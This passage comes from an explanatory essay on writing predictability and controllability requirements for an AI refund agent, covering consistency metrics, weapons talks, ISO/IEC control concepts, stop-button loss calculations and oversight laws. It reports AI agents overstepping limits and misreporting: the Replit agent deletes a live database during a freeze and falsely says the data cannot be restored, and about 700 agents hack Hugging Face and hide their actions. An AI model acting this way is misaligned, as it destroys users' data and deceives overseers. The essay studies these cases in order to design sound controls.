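Making the agent simpler doesn't solve the problem either. Anyone can predict what an agent that approves every claim will do, but to predict when it will be wrong, they have to work out which claims are valid, and that is the job the shop wanted the agent to do.

### Why moves get harder to predict while results get easier

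A very capable agent probably couldn't meet a requirement that an observer be able to predict its every action, according to an argument that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed from a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge had tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and an editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else."

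Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a spectator could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, they could play just as well by making the same moves. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, therefore can't predict all its moves. Yet the programmers knew that it would try to win, and the stronger it became, the surer they could be that it would succeed.

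To show that these are separate kinds of knowledge, Arbital describes a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities a spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator has the same forecast of the next move for both players but a very different forecast of the result. A move that the spectator thought unlikely is probably a good one that the spectator missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

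A rule that stops an agent whenever it surprises someone would produce more and more false alarms as the agent improved. An odd action is a warning sign in a weak agent, but in a strong one it may be a clever solution. If the refund agent looks up the weather in Aberdeen before answering a complaint about a late parcel, it may have lost track of its task, or it may be checking the courier's claim that bad weather caused the delay.

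According to Arbital, the chess argument fails in a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. It also fails where nobody can steer the result. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an uncertainty the size of an atom is as large as the disks. A brilliant pinball player's result is therefore unpredictable for a reason unrelated to skill. A requirement on outcomes should cover only those the agent can bring about, such as a correct payment, and not whether the customer shops there again.

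The most serious limit is that the spectator has to know the goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but the refund agent got its goal from training, which might have taught it to stop complaints instead of paying what the shop owes. If so, a more skilled agent would stop complaints more reliably, whether or not customers got the money they were owed.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that to predict an agent's actions, an observer has to capture the agent's model of its surroundings. A more intelligent agent has a better model, and a less intelligent observer by definition has a worse one, so the observer can't accurately predict what the agent will do. The paper concludes that people should try to predict the agent's goal, and must do so more precisely as agents get more capable, because a strong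 agent will pursue a slightly wrong goal much further than a weak one.

The proof may only rule out predicting everything an agent does. An observer with a crude model can still predict many particular things about a clever agent, including that it won't pay 500 pounds through a system that refuses payments over 200. Predicting the agent's goal is also hard, because past behaviour can fit several goals and theorems show how little it can establish in new conditions. It is therefore sensible to require predictable outcomes, backed by limits that hold even if everyone is wrong about the goal.

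One way to predict a stronger player's moves is to run a copy of it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this, since it says only that people can't predict the moves "without machine aid". Unlike a police dog, an AI agent can be copied, so a shop can first give a copy of its agent the same complaint in a sandbox, with no real money involved. How much the shop learns from this test depends on how consistently the agent behaves from one run to the next.

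### Predictable effects in the UN weapons talks

Diplomats have spent years negotiating a similar requirement for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator. A group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapons systems") drafts the text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft requirement covers the weapon's effects rather than its individual decisions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would forbid the use of such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require.

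The text also gives the people responsible for a weapon practical ways to make its effects predictable. They should limit which types of target it can attack on its own, how many times, for how long and over what area. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during use. These rules make prediction easier by leaving less to predict, as when a shop limits its agent to small orders.

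The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. In August 2026, the ICRC urged governments in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep several passages of the experts' July draft. These passages required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, along with tests in realistic and varied environments. They also required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

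The ICRC also wanted to limit these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, partly because people can predict the status of such objects further ahead. A tank will still be a military target when the weapon reaches it. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may have civilians on board again by the afternoon, so a judgement that was correct at launch can be wrong by the time the weapon hits.

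During the experts' talks, one delegate said that terms with separate technical meanings were difficult to use and supported putting a qualifier such as "adequately" before "predictable" and "explainable", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The word makes agreement easier because it postpones deciding how predictable is enough. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to another United Nations transcript. In November the convention's review conference fell short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia were opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). So far, the talks have produced agreed language about predictable effects, but no binding treaty and no number that a tester could use.

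### Measuring consistency

The most developed set of numbers for AI agents comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who define twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. For outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records $p$, the share of runs that succeed. The task then scores

$$(2p-1)^2$$

The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly between success and failure.

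Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times. Agent A succeeds in four of its five runs at every task. Agent B succeeds in every run at four of the tasks and fails every run at the fifth. Each task contributes $(2\times 0.8-1)^2=0.36$ for A and 1 for B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs on each task | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 5 | 4 |
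| Tasks solved every time | 0 | 4 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

A developer advertising A could truthfully say that it had solved every task. B is easier for the shop to use, because staff can take over the fifth kind of case. A is as inconsistent on this measure as an agent with 80% accuracy can be, and two customers with identical claims could easily get different answers from it.

This formula corrects the team's earlier version, which overestimated the variation between runs and so gave a score of 0 to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. Agent A would have scored 0 overall, the same as a coin toss. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard where the team publishes its scores, explains the mistake and credits the four people who reported it. Any document that still uses the old formula needs the corrected one.

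Even the corrected score is inflated after only five runs. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all come out the same by luck. The Princeton team chose the formula to describe the runs it had observed, which is reasonable for a dashboard. A requirement is about future runs, so it needs more than five test runs, and the number has to be calculated separately.

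Other metrics compare which kinds of action the agent took, in what order, and how much time and money it used. A robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If the refund agent gets 80% of complaints right in their original wording and 72% after rewording, it scores 0.9 on that metric.

### Measuring the agent's confidence

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's confidence in three ways. For calibration, the tester sorts $N$ cases into groups by the agent's confidence, then finds the average confidence $\bar c_b$ and the share of successes $\bar y_b$ in each group of $n_b$ cases:

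$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\big|$$

Princeton's *Methodology* uses ten groups of equal width, covering confidence from 0 to 10%, 10 to 20%, and so on.

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. The tester pairs every success with every failure and counts the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence $c$. Ties count as half a pair. With $n_{\text{succ}}$ successes and $n_{\text{fail}}$ failures,

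$$P_{\text{AUROC}}=\frac{\text{pairs with } c_{\text{success}}>c_{\text{failure}}\;+\;\tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{n_{\text{succ}}\times n_{\text{fail}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the agent's confidence is no help at all in picking out its failures. The Brier score combines both qualities. In this version the tester subtracts the average penalty from 1, so that higher is better, with $y_i$ as the result of case $i$ (1 or 0):

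$$P_{\text{brier}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Agent B, with its 20 successes and 5 failures, shows why calibration isn't enough. Suppose one version of B reports 80% confidence on every run, while another reports 90% on the four tasks it can do and 20% on the one it can't.

| Reported confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every run | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
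| 90% on four tasks, 20% on the fifth | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The perfectly calibrated version doesn't help the shop decide which cases to check. The other version's percentages are a little off, but sending every case below 50% to staff would catch every failure. If the shop plans to use the agent's confidence to sort cases, its requirement should set a minimum for discrimination rather than ask for calibration alone.

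The researchers obtained these scores by asking each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished the task. That is early enough for a question-answering system, but if an agent reports 20% confidence just after paying a refund, the shop finds out too late to stop the payment. A requirement should state that the agent reports its confidence before any step it can't undo, and the tester should measure that confidence at the same point.

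### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and cancellations. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data.

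Reliability improved slightly, mostly on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench and got worse on GAIA for some of the newest models. Most agents handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one.

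On Princeton's dashboard, the most accurate agent gets 80% of tasks right, but its discrimination is 0.54, so its confidence is nearly useless for sorting good answers from bad. The least accurate agent gets only 16.7% right but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency because it keeps failing at the same tasks. The best outcome consistency is 0.87, which, with five runs per task, means that between about a seventh and a fifth of tasks had mixed results. The researchers call outcome consistency low across the board. That is harsh for the best agents, though a shop that gave different answers to a seventh of its repeated claims would soon get complaints.

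On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still average well. A requirement should likewise state its safety limits separately, so that good consistency can't make up for an unauthorised payment.

The team's first results stopped at January 2026. The dashboard has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the general trend held. In late November 2026 it still lacked Claude Opus 4.8 and later models. The team has also closed some loopholes in its GAIA tests that let agents open a file containing the answers or find them on the web. The results come from two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools on each. That is a narrow basis for claims about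 agents in general, but τ-bench at least is close to the shop's own work.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. The researchers agree that an agent with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but think this has almost no practical relevance because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their reply is fair for an agent with 80% accuracy, whose outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but it gets weaker as accuracy rises. At 99% accuracy, outcome consistency is at least 0.96, so measuring it adds little for a narrow job that an agent does very well. Predicting which 1% of cases the agent will get wrong is still very useful, since in the shop those errors affect 20 customers a day.

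Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming agent should produce different ideas each time, and they let users leave out metrics that conflict with the agent's purpose. The shop could also leave out some metrics. It needs the same decision on the same claim, but it doesn't matter whether the agent checks the order or the returns policy first, unless an auditor has to follow the steps.

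### Systematic and random errors

Agent B's errors are systematic and agent A's are mostly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how this mixture changes as tasks get longer and models get larger. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, agent A's average on each task is 0.8. Its squared bias is $0.2^2=0.04$ and its variance is 0.16, so its error-incoherence is $0.16/0.20$, or 80%, while agent B's is zero.

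The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, even though both groups were about equally accurate.

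Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they apparently learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

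Deep Blue's results were predictable because it pursued its goal steadily through a whole game. The same reasoning may not apply to an agent whose failures on long tasks are mostly random. An observer can estimate how often such an agent will fail but not when, and its past failures won't help much in predicting the next one. Breaking a long task into short ones, with a check after each, may therefore improve predictability more than a better predictor would.

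Random errors can be reduced by averaging. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If agent A decides each case five times and the shop follows the majority, it will be right about 94% of the time, as long as its errors are independent. Agent B would stay at 80%. The researchers point out that this method is impractical for actions in the world, which can't be reset between attempts. The refund agent can avoid this problem by repeating only the decision and issuing any refund after the majority is known.

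The study concludes that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion deserves caution because the tasks had clear right answers and the researchers believe that the models' training objectives fitted them well. They worry that if the objective is badly chosen, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve. A refund agent rewarded for closing complaints would have such an objective. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

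### A requirement for the refund agent

The shop could now write a requirement that a tester can check. The numbers below are invented, but each line specifies a predictor, a time and a permitted error.

| What is predictable | Who predicts it, and when | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent will handle a case correctly | A screening program, before the agent opens the case | At least 99.8% of the cases it passes turn out right, and it passes at least 85% of all cases |
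| Whether a repeated claim gets the same decision | The assessor, from ten runs of each test case before approval | No more than 2% of test cases get mixed decisions |
| The week's total refunds, for a given number of claims | The operator, on the Monday | Within 5% in nine weeks out of ten |
| That no refund exceeds the price of the order | Anyone, for the whole period of approval | None |

The first line has two numbers because predictability trades off against performance. Without the 85%, a screening program could meet the requirement by passing only the ten easiest cases of the day to the agent. With it, the agent handles at least 1,700 of the 2,000 cases and gets three or four of them wrong, while staff spend up to 15 hours a day on the other 300. A shop with fewer staff would have to accept more errors or buy a better agent.

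The second line is there so that customers with the same claim get the same treatment, and so that the shop can learn something about the real run by rehearsing with a copy of the agent. It doesn't require the decisions to be right, so an agent that is wrong in the same way every time would pass. The payment software enforces the limit on refunds whatever the agent decides, so the limit doesn't depend on anyone understanding the agent, and it is a form of control as much as a prediction.

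## Writing a controllability requirement

The limit on each refund can also serve as the first line of a controllability requirement. For the other lines, the shop can borrow terms from TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

ISO/IEC set two conditions for controlling an AI system. The system has to show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and it has to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A refund agent with a stop button but no display of its payments would fail the first condition. ISO/IEC also hold that control comes from a person or another system outside the AI system, so an agent's assurance that it will behave doesn't count as control.

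### What the shop has to write down

The entries in the right-hand column are invented, like the shop.

| Part | Meaning | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Who exercises control | The duty manager or a named deputy; also the payment software, which can block payments by itself |
| Control points | Where control can take hold | Pause one case; approve a refund over 200 pounds; stop all copies; cut off access to the payment account |
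| Span of control | The control points that serve a particular purpose | For one doubtful claim, any member of staff may pause that case. For a fault that affects many customers, the duty manager may use every control point |
| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points | The manager signs in, and the system confirms this and shows the manager's name to all staff |
| Disengagement | A controller releases them | The manager can sign out only after a successor has signed in or the agent has stopped |
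| Transfer of control | The controller changes | The outgoing manager hands over a list of open cases and known faults |
| Safe state | A state in which people can leave the agent | No payment is under way, and every unfinished case is in the staff's queue |
| Cost of control | The resources that control uses up, and its side effects | An hour's stop holds up about 83 cases, which take staff about four hours to clear |

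Transfer changes who is in charge without applying any control, so the agent carries on as before, which makes transfer easy to get wrong. If the outgoing manager leaves at six and the next one signs in at ten past, nobody is in charge for ten minutes and nothing looks different. The rule about signing out prevents this gap.

In ISO/IEC's terms, a system is in an "out of control state" when it can't receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because a connection has failed. ISO/IEC also classes every uncertain state as unsafe, so if the manager's display goes blank, the shop must treat the agent as unsafe even though it may be working perfectly. The shop can't rely on sending a command to fix this, since it might not arrive. It could instead have the payment software block all refunds whenever it hasn't heard from the manager's system for 30 seconds.

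The entry for the safe state takes the most thought. A system can fail at its job and still be safe. ISO/IEC gives the example of an AI system that wrongly blocks a loan because it overestimates the risk of default, though the applicant might not call that safe. Stopping a refund agent for an afternoon is harmless, but British law generally gives an online shop 14 days to refund a returned order, so the stopped state is safe only for a limited time. The requirement should include that time limit.

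The requirement should also cover cases the agent has half finished. ISO/IEC define an atomic operation as one that is guaranteed to happen completely or not at all. The shop could make "cancel the order" and "record that we owe this customer 40 pounds" a single atomic operation in its own database, and pay customers from the resulting list of debts. If the manager presses stop partway through, the customer either still has an order or is on the list. The bank transfer can't be part of this operation because it happens outside the shop's database, so staff still have to check any transfer that was under way.

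This definition deliberately refers only to orders, debts and payments, not to anything inside the model. The shop can list every unpaid debt, but nobody can list every state of a deep-learning system in advance, as ISO/IEC acknowledge.

### Why an instruction is not a control point

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried the rollback function and it worked.

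ISO/IEC distinguish between a sufficient condition, which makes a system change state whenever it is met, and a necessary one, which must be met but does not guarantee the change. Lemkin's freeze was text that went into the model along with the rest of the conversation, and the agent kept its permission to alter the live data. Withdrawing that permission would have been a sufficient condition for the database to reject changes, and the deletion would have failed whatever command the model produced.

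Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible. The company responded by separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything. Both changes put the restriction in the software around the model, which is what Lemkin had needed.

Instructions are still useful. The shop tells its agent the returns policy in plain English, and the agent nearly always follows it. But if the agent ignores an instruction in one case out of a thousand, that affects two customers a day. The shop may be able to tolerate its agent misapplying the returns policy twice a day, but probably not deleting a database twice a day. A requirement should therefore list instructions as a way of directing the work, not as control points.

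### Controllability in control theory

Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, has its own definition of controllability, which dates from Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. In the simplest case, the state $x$ changes in steps:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the input at step $t$, $A$ describes how the state would change with no input, and $B$ describes where the input acts. If the state consists of $n$ numbers, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix

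$$\big[\,B\;\;AB\;\;A^2B\;\dots\;A^{n-1}B\,\big]$$

has rank $n$, which means that the inputs can push the state in $n$ independent directions.

Suppose a unit that heats and cools stands in one of two adjoining rooms, and ignore any heat that flows back from the second room to the first. With the two temperatures as the state,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}a&0\\c&d\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \big[\,B\;\;AB\,\big]=\begin{pmatrix}1&a\\0&c\end{pmatrix}$$

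The number $c$ is the share of the first room's warmth that passes through the wall at each step. If $c$ isn't zero, the rank is 2, and the unit can bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures. If the wall is a perfect insulator, $c$ is zero, the rank is 1, and the unit can't affect the second room.

Bhargava and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *What's the Magic Word?* They treated words added to the prompt as the input and asked which outputs some short input could produce. If $x_0$ is the text already in front of the model, the reachable outputs are

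$$R_k(x_0)=\{\,y:\ \text{some input } u \text{ of at most } k \text{ tokens makes } y \text{ the model's most likely output}\,\}$$

The researchers could make models such as Llama-7b produce the correct next token (a word or part of a word) more than 97% of the time by adding inputs of at most ten tokens to passages from Wikipedia. They could get each of the 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time, and short inputs could sometimes make even the least likely token the most likely.

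These models are small and old, and choosing the next token is very different from handling a refund. Still, the result illustrates how different the two definitions are. By Kalman's standard such a model is highly controllable, which should alarm the shop because its customers also write text that goes into the model. Control theory requires only that a suitable input exists, whoever supplies it, whereas TS 8200 requires the controller to have authority.

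A stop button, by contrast, adds almost nothing to controllability in Kalman's sense, because it gives access to only one state, "off". But it is the first thing an engineer following TS 8200 would ask for. That specification also covers the resources a stop requires and its effect on the surroundings, which are not part of Kalman's definition.

The mathematical approach is more useful when the shop wants to correct the agent without stopping it. A manager who types "be stricter about missing receipts" assumes that these words can produce the intended behaviour, and control theory offers a way to check this. *GenCtrl* (2026) presents a method for estimating from samples which outputs a person can obtain from a model in a dialogue. It found that controllability was fragile and depended heavily on the experimental setting. A correction that works in one kind of conversation may therefore fail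 in another, so the shop has to test it in each kind.

### How much the agent does before it stops

In ordinary work the refund agent finishes a case every 43 seconds, so a stop that takes four seconds will rarely let through more than one payment. A faulty agent may be much faster. If it gets caught in a loop and pays out 40 pounds twice a second, it will make eight more payouts in those four seconds, totalling 320 pounds. If the shop runs fifty identical copies, they may well all have the same fault, and together they would make 400 payouts in that time, totalling 16,000 pounds.

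In general the loss is

$$L=n\,r\,t\,v$$

where $n$ is the number of copies, $r$ is how many payouts each makes per second, $t$ is the time in seconds and $v$ is the average payout. The four seconds cover only the time between pressing the button and the last payment. Someone first has to notice the fault, and how quickly people manage that is a matter for tests with real staff. If it takes them an hour, the stop itself hardly matters.

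The shop can do better by changing the other terms in the formula. Three possible controls are a rate limit of one payout every ten seconds for all copies together, a spending cap that blocks payments once they reach 5,000 pounds in any 60 minutes, and a one-day delay before money leaves the account.

| Arrangement | Loss during a four-second stop | Loss if nobody notices for an hour |
|---|---|---|
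| One copy, no limits | £320 | £288,000 |
| Fifty copies, no limits | £16,000 | £14.4 million |
| Fifty copies with the rate limit | £40 | £14,400 |
| Fifty copies with the spending cap | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Fifty copies with the one-day delay | None, if staff cancel the payments | None, if staff cancel the payments |

The rate limit has to apply to the payment account that all the copies share. If each copy had its own allowance of one payout every ten seconds, fifty copies could still pay out 720,000 pounds in an hour.

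Of the three, only the spending cap fixes the maximum loss even if nobody notices the fault. Fifty faulty copies would reach the cap in 1.25 seconds, before a person could press the button. Payments must then stay blocked until someone re-enables them, or the loop will start spending again when the hour is up. The drawback is that the cap could also block valid claims when the shop is busy. If cases arrive evenly, the shop pays out at most about 3,300 pounds an hour, but claims could exceed the cap in the week after Christmas.

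The delay causes little inconvenience here because customers often wait several days for a card refund anyway. It makes the payment reversible, but not the email telling the customer that the money is on its way. ISO/IEC warn that some side effects are impossible to undo, and the shop should list these for each action. An agent that can delete customer accounts needs a separate limit on deletions, since a spending cap doesn't restrict them.

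A shop could also limit how many actions an agent takes in a row before a person has to let it continue. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes this kind of limit for advanced agents, mainly to prevent human extinction. If experience shows that sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow $T$. He counts actions because they are easy to observe, whereas the state of a complicated environment is hard even to define. This is a fair criticism of any approach that depends on the controller seeing the system's state.

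The weak point is Osogami's assumption that each single action is harmless under normal conditions because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones. Replit's developers hadn't excluded deleting a live database. The number of steps is also a poor measure of spending. With a limit of 30 actions, a refund agent stuck in its loop could pay out 1,200 pounds, and fifty copies could pay out 60,000. The limit is a useful backstop, but the shop should set the spending cap first.

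### Finding the controls that are missing

The shop sees the need for a spending cap as soon as it adds up the possible spending. Other gaps are harder to see because every part is working as intended. Safety engineers developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such gaps in industries where accidents kill people. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt it to AI. They argue that traditional methods work best when an analyst can trace an accident to a broken component, but that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

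The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. For the shop, these include paying people who aren't owed money and failing to pay those who are. The analyst then identifies the hazards, the system states that can lead to those losses, such as an agent that keeps paying while nobody is watching.

The analyst then draws the control structure, showing who sends commands to what and what information comes back. The duty manager controls the refund agent, which controls payments and orders. As Barrett and colleagues point out, an AI system can be both a controller and the thing under control. The analyst may find a gap from the drawing alone, such as an arrow from the agent to the payment account with no arrow from the account back to the manager.

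The analyst then asks how each command could lead to a hazard. The manager might fail to press stop when the agent is overpaying, press it when nothing is wrong, press it too late, or restart the agent before anyone has fixed the fault. Finally, the analyst works out why a sensible person would do any of these things.

Often the reason is that the controller's picture of the system, which STPA calls the process model, is wrong. Suppose the shop starts the day with forty copies of the agent, and the manager's stop command goes only to the copies on that morning's list. At noon an engineer adds ten more to deal with a backlog. At three o'clock all fifty go wrong and the manager presses stop. The display correctly shows that every copy on the list has stopped, but the other ten go on paying out 800 pounds a second.

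The manager followed the procedure, the button worked, and the engineer had good reason to add capacity. But the shop lacked a stop control that acts on the payment account, which all copies have to use however many there are. It also lacked a display that counts payments leaving the account rather than commands sent to the agents. Testing the button with forty copies would not reveal either gap.

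A picture can also be wrong because it came from the agent. Lemkin would have lost his data if he had believed the agent's statement about the rollback. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) cites a more serious case from July 2026, in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done. The shop should therefore take its figures from the bank and its own payment software, and treat the agent's account of its work as separate evidence.

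STPA lists ways to lose control but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. An analyst who has never thought of extra copies won't include them in the diagram. Barrett and colleagues examine only a simple control structure in normal operation. They leave systems of several AI agents, and controllers that combine people with AI, to later work, and they don't address whether an agent has the right aims. The shop's fifty refund agents, with a manager and automatic payment controls, already go beyond that simple structure, so the shop would have to extend the method on its own.

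### What laws and company codes demand

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to TS 8200. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much.

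These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days before that date and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. The stand-alone category includes AI for employment, education and credit assessment. It probably doesn't include a shop's refund agent, so the shop can use Article 14 as a model without being bound by it.

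US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and its effect depends heavily on who decides what is appropriate. More concretely, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further input from the operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact with its operator, it must not choose new targets by itself.

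The rule about lost contact is most worth copying for the refund agent, because Article 14 doesn't specify what a system should do when its overseer can't reach it. Neither text sets a maximum stopping time, which is reasonable for rules that cover thousands of different systems. The shop therefore has to choose its own limit, here four seconds, and justify it with a calculation like the one above.

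AI companies' codes instead describe how the model itself should behave. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude generally to put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may disagree openly and decline to help with something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape correction. Anthropic reasons that training might have given the model flawed values without anyone noticing, so people need to be able to correct it.

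Microsoft published a draft code for its own models on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure even if it lets them finish the task, BNN Bloomberg reports. They must also stay within the goals that operators set. Any AI agents they delegate work to must have limits at least as strict and must also obey shutdown instructions, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). The delegation rule matters because stopping the refund agent isn't enough if a second agent is still issuing vouchers on its behalf. Microsoft intends the revised code to guide its models from 2027.

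Both codes work through training, so they affect what a model tends to do when someone presses stop. Testers need to measure how reliably models accept being stopped. A model with such training is preferable to one without it, but the code is still closer to Lemkin's freeze than to a database permission. The shop should require that cutting off access to the payment account ends all payouts within four seconds, even if the agent keeps trying to make them.

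## What past behaviour shows about new conditions

In its first year, the refund agent paid nearly every customer who chose to attach a photograph of faulty goods, and was almost always right to do so. The shop now plans to make photographs compulsory. If the agent has been checking the photographs for damage, little will change. But it may have treated any photograph as the sign of an honest claim, which worked because dishonest customers seldom sent one. In that case, once photographs are compulsory, the agent will pay dishonest customers whatever their photographs show.

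Both explanations fit almost every decision in the log. Another ten years of voluntary photographs would do little to show which is correct, because the explanations lead to different predictions only for a kind of claim that customers rarely made.

### What an observer can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer from such a record. Their assumptions are generous to the observer. The agent acts as if it had a world model, an internal picture of what causes what, and chooses whatever that model predicts will score best. The model is "grounded" in the training setting, meaning that it is right about the effects of each decision there. The observer has unlimited data on the circumstances, decisions and results, including the results of decisions that the agent tried only while exploring, but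 can't see the model.

An agent is weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every world model that fits the record, some other decision is better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety. For example, the shop may not mind whether the agent asks for a receipt or a second photograph, as long as it won't pay without checking.

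Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Each patient has blood pressure at level 0 or level 1 and belongs to one of five equally common types that nobody can observe. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. A and B are two world models the AI might have.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Which treatment works without the drug | With the drug, in model A | With the drug, in model B |
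|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 |
| 2 | Level 0 | Only 1 | Neither | Only 0 |
| 3 | Level 0 | Only 0 | Only 1 | Only 0 |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | Only 1 | Only 0 |
| Success of treatment 0 | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success of treatment 1 | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Without the drug, the two models agree on every patient, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. With the drug, an AI that has model A will choose treatment 1 and an AI that has model B will choose treatment 0.

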